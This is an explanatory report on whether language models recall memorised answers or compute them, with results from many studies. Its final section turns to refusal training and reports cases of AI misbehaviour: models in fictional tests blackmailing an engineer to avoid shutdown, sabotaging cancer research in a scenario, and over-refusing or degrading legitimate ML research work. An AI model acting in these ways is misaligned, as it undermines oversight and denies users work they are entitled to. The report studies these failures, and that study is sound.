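A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose that four of the eight attempts reach the right answer by reasoning and the other four fail. The average is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and each successful attempt has an advantage of 1. Now suppose that three of the failures instead recall the answer and attach some irrelevant reasoning to it. The average rises to 0.75, and all seven right answers, whether reasoned or recalled, have an advantage of about 0.38, so good reasoning is rewarded less than before.

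*FARL* (forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning) tries to prevent this by adding an unlearning step after each update. This step makes the model less likely to produce the correct answer straight from the question, without reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained two distilled models on 1,353 questions in mathematics and logic, and used the tug-of-war to measure the influence of cues and memory:

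| Model | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects | Cue wins | Memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 72.5% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 38.1% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 74.5% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| with FARL | 89.1% | 75.7% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76.9% | 69.0% | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 71.2% | 35.6% | 23.1% |
| with FARL | 92.4% | 72.4% | 29.5% | 20.1% |

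Wang and colleagues report that FARL improved R1-Llama-8B's accuracy, relative to the original model, by 22.8 percent in the training subjects and 5.8 percent in other subjects. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of both gains, and FARL itself added 2.2 and 1.2 percentage points beyond that. In R1-Qwen-7B, FARL added 1.2 points in other subjects but lost 0.8 in the training subjects. Both models therefore gained slightly outside the training subjects, as one would hope from a method that discourages recall, but this evidence comes from only two models.

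The effect on recall is less clear. R1-Qwen-7B followed planted memories more often after FARL than before any of this training, perhaps because it had become much less likely to follow cues. Before the training, the same model followed memory 55 percent of the time on the free-form questions but only 6 percent of the time on the questions here. Whether a model follows memory or reasoning evidently depends a great deal on the questions, so it would be a mistake to describe it as generally relying on either.

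### Is there a switch between reasoning and memory?

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argue that models have something like a dial. They gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for memory, and recorded the residual stream just before each answer began. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

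r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

The same direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects, formats and languages. Programming problems, which plausibly need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary. The researchers also pushed models along the direction by adding a multiple of r to their activity. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 24.2 to 33.5 percent. Pushing the other way raised its score on the memory questions from 41.1 to 48.3 percent. On school maths problems in English, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points.

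The problem is that the labels describe the questions, not how the models answered them. For MMLU-Pro, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score how much reasoning each question needs, and showed it only the questions. For the other tests, they gave whole datasets a single label, such as reasoning for school maths and memory for questions about obscure facts. But a model may remember the answer to 7 × 8 and compute 17 × 8, and a direction that marks multiplication would not distinguish the two.

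The direction's correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores in Llama 3 8B therefore shows that the model represents what kind of question it has received, but it doesn't show which strategy the model then uses. Hong and colleagues do offer a demonstration with 184 questions on which the direction and GPT-4o's label disagreed. Pushing the model towards the label raised its accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. But they had picked questions that the model got wrong, so its accuracy could not fall, and almost any disturbance would have corrected some answers.

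Their most relevant evidence comes from school maths problems with changed numbers. Weakening the direction hurt performance more on these than on the originals, and weakening it slightly even helped a little on the originals. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the original problems and the direction affected computation. Both sets contain the same kind of question, so question type can't easily explain the difference, although the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder.

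Other studies show that such a signal can easily mislead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100 percent accurate, but fell to chance when the researchers removed information about the questions' source and format. This drop is unsurprising because each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the source was bound to remove the label too. In a more informative test, pushing the model along the directions between types had no significantly greater effect than pushing it in random directions.

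Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined individual features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 set-ups, inserting a few words associated with them into ordinary text activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features. Such a feature may respond to the word "wait" rather than to reconsideration. Neither study tested Hong and colleagues' direction, which separates too many kinds of dataset to reflect only one format.

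A fairer test would label each answer by the method the model used and compare questions of the same kind. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a similar design. It labels each written solution as derivation or brute-force enumeration, then tests whether a probe can predict the label from the model's activity at various points in its reasoning. For comparison, it shuffles the labels only among problems that use the same mathematical function and come from the same test set, so a probe can't beat this baseline just by recognising the type of problem. Derivation and enumeration are both forms of computation, so the paper doesn't compare retrieval with computation. The same design could do so by comparing sums a model has memorised with equally hard sums it hasn't, if an independent method first established which sums were memorised.

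### Recognising a name

There is better evidence for a mechanism that selects a strategy when the choice is between recalling a fact and declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other.

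The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

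Certain attention heads move facts about a named person to the end of the question. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for people the model had learned about. Recognition therefore seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts, as well as whether it reports them.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. Haiku answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented or obscure name. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport. However, they needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make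 Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they traced is incomplete.

This resembles the human feeling of knowing, and it can produce the same mistake, in which a familiar part of the question prompts an attempt to recall an answer that isn't in memory. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher it didn't recognise. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline. In Schunn and colleagues' experiments, people who had practised 23 × 27 likewise chose to retrieve an answer to 23 # 27.

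Unlike the people in those experiments, who could calculate the answer instead of retrieving it, a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper can only guess or decline. Another difference is that the known-name features are quite sensitive to small changes in the name, as the film titles show. Haiku got the Karpathy example wrong because the name was right and only the requested fact was missing.

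*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate what a model knows from its judgement of what it knows. The researchers asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and compared the probability of "yes" with the models' actual answers. In Qwen2.5 models, the signal behind this judgement was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, while earlier work had placed stored facts about a third of the way through.

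Teaching the seven models new facts made their answers better but made six of them worse at judging which questions they could answer. Some became too cautious and others overconfident. In the version with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent, but the probability that it gave a higher "yes" score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't fell from 74 to 52 percent. Random scoring would give 50 percent. Further training on the judgements reversed the decline. The result resembles Schwartz and Metcalfe's finding that people can become better at recalling an answer without any stronger feeling of knowing it.

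### Deciding how long to reason

For many questions, a reasoning model can recall an answer, decline, or keep writing. The user partly decides which through the model's settings. Sahoo and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's thinking mode for their experiments, and other models have effort settings like those Hu and Wang compared. Within a setting, the model either continues its reasoning or begins its answer at every token, so it has no separate moment of choice like the one in Reder and Ritter's experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found that even the opening word can affect which kind of reasoning follows.

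Fu and colleagues propose making the decision explicit. Their method trains a model to write a short piece of reasoning, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. A "no" could also send the question to a stronger model or to a search of outside documents. The training reward is

reward = judgement + answer + format − λ × length of the reasoning

where the first three terms score each part of the response and λ is the cost of each token. This has the same form as rational strategy selection in people. Declining a question that the model could have answered carries a penalty, so caution isn't free.

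They place the model's judgement of whether it can solve a problem after some reasoning, because that judgement changes as the model writes. On competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B was often undecided at first, then moved towards a firm yes or no. But they measured how well the earlier judgements predicted the final one, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work in which long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to assess themselves.

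People use the feeling of knowing to decide how long to search their memory. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes an experiment in which people searched longer before giving up on answers they were more likely to recall. A model that reasons at length may sometimes also be searching for a stored answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that reasoning helps language models recall facts that they have stored but can't produce when asked directly. It compares this to a person who has a word on the tip of the tongue and thinks of related things until it comes.

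## Does the mixture predict where capabilities fail?

If a learner retrieves the answers to some questions and computes the rest, its accuracy is

accuracy = r × a_R + (1 − r) × a_C

where r is the share of questions it answers by retrieval, a_R is its accuracy when it retrieves and a_C is its accuracy when it computes. Two students, Ann and Ben, can get the same score with very different values of r:

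| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers retrieved | 80% | 20% |
| Right when retrieving | 95% | 95% |
| Right when computing | 60% | 86.25% |
| Score on familiar questions | 88% | 88% |
| Score on new questions, always computing | 60% | 86% |
| Score on new questions, retrieving as often as before | 12% | 69% |

The last row assumes that a retrieved answer to a new question is always wrong. Ann can then be right only on the 20 percent of questions she still computes, so her score is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent. Her score falls by 28 points if she recognises that the questions are new and by 76 points if she doesn't, so strategy selection affects it at least as much as the share of answers she has memorised.

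On new questions, the formula becomes

accuracy = (1 − s) × a_C

where s is the share of questions on which the learner wrongly retrieves. One test score can't reveal both s and a_C. Ann scores 60 percent on new questions if she always computes, but Ben also scores 60 percent if he wrongly retrieves on 30 percent of them. So does a student who has memorised nothing but finds the new questions harder than the old ones. Much of the argument about altered tests is over which of these explanations is right.

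### Equal scores, different strategies

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new MNLI items, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93 percent of the items.

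The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will classify it as if it does. On swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on MNLI, so the ordinary test could not distinguish the copies that relied on it from those that used grammar.

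Both strategies work on sentences a model has never seen, so the copies differed in their heuristics rather than in how much they had memorised. The experiment shows only that models with equal scores can use different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found the same division in the copies' weights. The copies that generalised and those that relied on shared words lay in separate *basins* of the loss, which roughly means that gradually turning one kind into the other requires passing through worse models.

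Chance differences between training runs also matter in small transformers, such as those Gibson and colleagues trained on 94 Markov chains. It is hard to know how far a leading language model's strategies depend on chance, because repeating McCoy and colleagues' experiment on one would mean training it many times, which is too expensive.

*MERGE* (2025), a newer test of the same kind of inference, measures instability within a single model. It makes minimal changes to the wording of sentence pairs and counts an item as solved only if the model is right on a set share of its variants. Models did well on individual variants, but most scored below their original results once they had to be right on more than about half of each item's variants.

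Part of that fall comes from requiring a model to get every variant of an item right. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of variants right and each item has ten. If its mistakes are all on one fifth of the items, it still solves the other 80 percent. If they are spread at random, it solves only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The result therefore indicates that the models' mistakes were scattered, with a model often solving one variant of an item and failing another.

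### Changing the rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* compared the usual and altered versions of eleven tasks. Without written steps, GPT-4 got every two-digit addition right in base 10 but only 23.4 percent right in base 9. With written steps, the gap was smaller but still large, and it was widest for four-digit numbers:

| Digits in each number | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
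| 3 | 87.1% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 14.6% |

The researchers also checked whether models understood the altered rule by asking which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these right, so it had mostly understood. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, got only 47.5 percent. Its fall in accuracy from 99.8 percent in base 10 to 0.2 percent in base 9 may therefore be partly due to misunderstanding the rule, as well as to using a method that works only in base 10.

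Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8 percent of the time, but only 53.6 percent when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Guessing would give 50 percent. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5 percent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 percent in a version of Python where lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

Familiarity from training seemed to help even among the altered rules. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. But including sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on two-digit additions in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the procedure, so its score without examples greatly understated a_C.

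An altered task can also be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memorization. One of the eleven tasks was to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might need an extra step to do this, recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one, and they conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

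These scores date from 2023, and the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 did better in unusual bases, though unevenly. Changing only the names in a problem seems to have little effect on recent models. *INDUCTION* (2026), which tests whether models can find logical formulas that define a concept, includes a small trial in which properties called P and Q were renamed "Foo" and "Bar". After the change, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 22 of 30 problems instead of 20, and Google's Gemini 3 solved 10 instead of 12. Thirty problems are too few to detect a modest effect, but neither model's score fell sharply.

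### Changing names and numbers

The best-known altered test uses GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems that many models have probably met in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. They also made versions with two extra conditions to work through, and versions with a remark that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer:

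| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Models performed better with new names than with new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated the solution steps in their training data.

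By the formula, very different strategy mixtures could explain why the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-it, an open model from Google, fell from 87 to 79.1 percent. If the model computes whenever a problem is new and its remembered answers are always right, it must have retrieved about 38 percent of the original answers, because 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.791 is 0.87. If it is instead equally accurate with both strategies on the originals, but gives the old answers to new versions when it retrieves, retrieving 9 percent of the time is enough to explain the fall. If the new problems were harder, or the original score was high by chance, the model need not have retrieved anything.

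The original score could partly reflect luck, because it comes from only 100 problems. A model whose true accuracy is 87 percent will often score three or four points higher or lower on a set that small. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 scores on new versions. They accept that their results would not be statistically significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues prefer, which allow for chance in both sets.

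Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis doesn't treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. This doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected, since a real drop can be too small to detect. In the original study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the typical set of new ones. But all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than their new versions, nearly every model would have scored lower on the new ones.

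The originals do seem to have been easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded. They measured the load of numbers in a problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written in digits. A problem with the numbers 12 and 5 has a load of 1.8, and one with 85 and 40 has a load of 3.5. After they corrected for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

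Długosz and colleagues then changed how the eight models had to answer. When phi-2, a small Microsoft model, wrote a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, its drop disappeared, so the drop probably came from arithmetic errors with larger numbers. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. Even for these two models, the drop appeared only with the original prompt and not with the four alternatives. A model might need the usual wording to retrieve a memorised answer, but it could also just be sensitive to the format.

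The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. They can't have recalled the answer to the original problem. They seem to have used the heuristic that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, which is nearly always true in problems written for children. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark mostly didn't help.

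In 2026, Golsefid tested somewhat newer models on the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 97 and 95 percent when the problems contained irrelevant sentences, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 68 percent. This suggests progress, although the added sentences, unlike the remark about small kiwis, were not chosen to lead models into an extra step. Golsefid also kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still get a reworded problem right. Success on the reworded problems is therefore not evidence of computation.

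Some of Golsefid's other problems had no answer. All four models flagged missing essential information in 92 to 95 percent of cases. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7 to 8 percent of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. More accurate arithmetic would not fix this, because the models applied a sound procedure to a question that called for a different response. This is a failure of strategy selection, even though retrieval may play no part in it.

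Logic puzzles avoid the problem of larger numbers. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They changed either a whole statement or one small part of it. Suppose Amy says, "Bob is a knight," and Bob says, "Amy and I are of different kinds." If Amy were a knight, Bob would be one too, but then his statement would be false. So Amy is a knave, and because her statement is false, Bob is also a knave. If Amy instead says, "Bob is a knave," the reasoning is just as long, but Bob is now a knight.

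Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on such puzzles. The models learned to solve almost all of the puzzles they had trained on, but did worse when those puzzles were changed slightly. The training also made them better at puzzles they had not seen. Memorization and a more general skill therefore grew together, and a large gap between familiar and altered puzzles did not mean that the models had learned only answers.

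### Unusual inputs in a chain of thought

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, linked failures on unusual inputs to the training data. They used OLMo 2 13B because its training data is public and searchable. They made school maths problems less usual by enlarging the numbers (12 might become 13 × 12 + 17, or 173), turning them into decimals or writing them in base 2. The capitalisation task normally required the model to capitalise a book title correctly, but the unusual version required it to capitalise the first letter of the last word.

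| Task | Usual, with steps | Unusual, with steps | Usual, direct | Unusual, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalising titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The lower scores on unusual inputs aren't enough to establish that the model relies on memorization, although Li and colleagues interpret them that way. Arithmetic with 173 is also harder than arithmetic with 12, and longer lists are harder to count. The capitalisation results are better evidence. On ordinary titles, the model did far better when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps, as one would expect if it had stored the familiar titles and working through them interfered with recall.

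The researchers gave each token in the model's reasoning a memorization score, which is the highest of three measures. For the first, they took the 20 most likely candidates for the next token and counted how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. They then calculated the correlation between the model's ranking of the candidates and their ranking by count. The other two measure associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit "pitanga" in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5" times. The 5 scored 0.81 on the first measure, so the model's preferences closely followed how often different words come after "appearing" in ordinary text, which doesn't indicate how many times "pitanga" is in the list.

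Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on usual inputs, but lower scores on unusual inputs. The formula predicts a reversal like this for a learner that keeps retrieving when it should compute, because retrieval raises accuracy on familiar questions and lowers it on new ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because a high correlation shows that the model's predictions matched common word sequences, not that those sequences caused the answer. A model that computed the right token could make similar predictions if that token was also common.

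### Does fine-tuning memorize and reinforcement learning generalize?

Chu and colleagues gave one answer in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers, and RL is reinforcement learning. In one of their tasks, models combined the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance under the changed rule, and SFT made it worse.

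Wang and colleagues cite this work to explain why distilled models followed planted memories more often than models they class as trained by reinforcement learning. Their comparison doesn't separate the two methods cleanly. It puts the Qwen3 models in the reinforcement learning group, but according to the Qwen3 technical report, the smaller ones were largely distilled from bigger models. Reinforcement learning can also reward a remembered answer, which is the problem FARL tries to solve.

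Some fine-tuning fails in the way Chu and colleagues describe. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that each had one extra condition. The model became slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra conditions. It seems to have learned a procedure, or a set of heuristics, that fits one level of difficulty. It did not simply store answers, because the test problems came from templates it had not trained on.

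Other results contradict the slogan. The networks that grokked modular addition learned a general rule from supplied answers, without reinforcement learning, and the GPT-2 XL model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned could add numbers in combinations it had not seen. Xie and colleagues' puzzle solvers also improved on puzzles outside their training data. The range of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method. If the same few questions repeat, a model can lower its loss or earn reward by remembering the answers, which raises r. When the questions vary but share a rule, learning that rule lowers the loss or earns reward, depending on the method, and a_C rises.

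Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage when the training data is narrow. It trains a model on its own attempts, including different solutions that reach the same answer, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of solutions trains the model to reproduce each one word for word. To isolate this advantage, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same starting model and questions, vary how often each question repeats, and give the fine-tuned model several solutions per question.

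### Problems with no stored answer

No model can retrieve the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's account in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made at least some progress on roughly 9 percent. The model may have relied heavily on memorised techniques, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them in new ways.

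ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar environments, gives similar evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in March 2026 that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up. Developers may have trained their models on similar environments in the meantime. That training would have taught the models ways to explore an environment and work out its rules, rather than a list of answers. Using such methods is what this report means by computation.

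Models have also failed on new problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results can't be compared directly.

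These findings are compatible. In all three cases, retrieving a finished answer was impossible or nearly so, and the score therefore depended mainly on a_C. The results show that a_C varies widely between kinds of work. A model can check many steps of a proof as it goes, and an environment responds to every action, but an experiment in AI research can take a long time to show whether an idea was good. The mathematics result also counts the successes among thousands of problems, while Epoch AI's result concerns a single problem. So the failure to invent a training method isn't evidence that the models were relying on memory, and the proofs don't show that the same models compute their answers to familiar questions.

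### Has anyone predicted the failures in advance?

To use the strategy mixture for forecasting, researchers have to measure it and predict the result before testing the model on new inputs. No study appears to have done this for a large language model, though several have done part of it.

Li and colleagues used their memorization score to look for mistakes. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for a token picked at random. On word problems, the figures were 45.5 and 15.8 percent. But another model had already identified the faulty step, so the score helped locate the error within it and did not predict which questions the model would get wrong.

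Djiré and colleagues measured memorization in eight code models and found large differences. StarCoder's sensitivity to small changes in the input reached 0.8 on one benchmark, while the Qwen model stayed below 0.4 on most. But sensitivity is itself a drop in performance on altered inputs, so using it to predict failure on such inputs would be nearly circular.

The closest result for language models is that their use of shared circuits predicted whether they could generalise between digits and number words. This result predicts behaviour from mechanism, as a real forecast would. However, two formats can share a circuit made of heuristics or even of stored sums, so circuit sharing does not measure what proportion of its answers a model retrieves. Juneja and colleagues' basins sort copies of BERT into two groups from the weights alone, but someone still has to test at least one copy to find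 out which group generalises.

Prediction has worked much better with small networks. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, and Song and Ye predicted how the network size at which grokking begins would vary between versions of a task. In both cases, the researchers knew the rule and could train a network on random answers to see how it memorised. Neither is usually possible with a language model.

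For a fair test on a language model, researchers could first estimate r and a_C by comparing OLMo's answers to common sums with its answers to equally hard rare ones. They would then predict its accuracy on new sums, or on sums in another base, before measuring it. The forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on the model's ordinary score, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* found to be a fairly good guide to performance under changed rules.

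They would also need to estimate s, the share of new questions on which the model wrongly retrieves. One way is to sort its mistakes on a separate set of altered questions by likely cause. If 4,738 + 2,685 becomes 4,738 + 2,695 and the model still answers 7,423, it has probably recalled the old sum. If it answers 7,333, it has more likely dropped a carry. The accuracy scores that most altered benchmarks report don't distinguish these two mistakes.

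## Does refusal training teach cases or a policy?

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or emptying someone's bank account. They fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, or use reinforcement learning that rewards refusals. The model could learn what harmful requests look like and refuse anything similar. Or it could learn a policy, a general account of which help does harm and why, and apply it to each new request. Both strategies lead to the same answer on requests that resemble the training examples.

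Suppose a model scores each request from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the harmful requests in the model's training data, and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. An *agent* here is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps.

| Request | Harmful? | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for dinner | No | 0.1 |
| A harmful task, as one step in an agent's work | Yes | 0.4 |
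| How to "kill a process" on a computer | No | 0.6 |
| The same harmful task, as a question in a chat | Yes | 0.9 |

Killing a process means stopping a program, so the question about it is harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses that question but carries out the harmful task when it comes up as a step in an agent's work. Raising the threshold to 0.7 corrects the needless refusal, and lowering it to 0.3 makes the model refuse the harmful step, but no threshold does both, because the harmless question resembles the training examples more closely than the harmful step does. A model that applied a sound policy would make neither mistake.

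Real mistakes are harder to interpret. A model with a policy can refuse too much if the policy is too strict, or help with something harmful because it misunderstood the request. And a model with enough stored examples could get all four requests right. The most useful evidence therefore comes from settings the safety training left out.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers call needless refusal *over-refusal* or *exaggerated safety*. The best-known test for it, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts. Safe prompts that contain alarming words have unsafe counterparts, so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" can't do well on both. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses the question about killing a process to explain this design. When the test appeared, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright, as one would expect if it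 reacted partly to wording.

A later test, OR-Bench, uses the same idea on a larger scale. It adds a control set of 600 toxic prompts in ten categories to its harmless ones, because a model could avoid over-refusal by never refusing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which uses both tests, mentions a concern that XSTest has become too easy for the best models. Their higher scores on the same prompts could mean that they have learned a better policy, or that they have trained on many similar examples, perhaps including XSTest's own prompts, which are public.

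Over-refusal is also hard to identify in ordinary use. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that Anthropic blamed excessive caution. A spokesperson said that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills during training. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model could have given a better one or lacked the skill. XSTest would not help, because it counts only refusals and would miss answers that are worse than the model could give.

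### From chat to agents

Safety training can cover a narrower range of inputs than capability training. For example, a model may learn to read dozens of languages from its training text but see most of its refusal examples in English. In 2023, researchers found that leading chat models refused harmful requests less reliably in less common languages. This is consistent with models learning specific cases rather than a general policy, although a model may also fail to refuse because it understands the language too poorly to tell what the request is for.

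The move from chat to agents gives clearer evidence, because the language stays the same. An earlier study had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, where some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all the training meant to make those models helpful, honest and harmless consisted of chats without tool use. Such training had worked well enough for models used mostly for chat.

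Kutasov and colleagues considered whether another part of training had encouraged the bad behaviour, but concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Better safety data improved behaviour with the rest of training unchanged, and further reinforcement learning improved it more. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because good safety data might also counteract a problem that began elsewhere in training.

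One result from Kutasov and colleagues looks very much like recall of stored cases. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A policy against sabotage shouldn't depend on the name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

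They also added more varied instructions and a list of tools to existing refusal training exercises, leaving the user's request unchanged and choosing tools that were of no use for it. The model trained on these exercises improved faster on the agent scenarios than a model trained on the plain chats, and the gain was small but significant. A model that already had a fully general policy would have had less to learn from seeing the same requests next to a list of tools.

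### Training a model to recall a policy

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* in 2024 to teach models the policy directly. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant part of a written safety policy. It writes a chain of thought that uses the policy to reach an answer, and a second model, also given the policy, discards the bad attempts. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. To produce similar reasoning, the model has to recall the policy from its weights. The developers then train it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that is given the policy.

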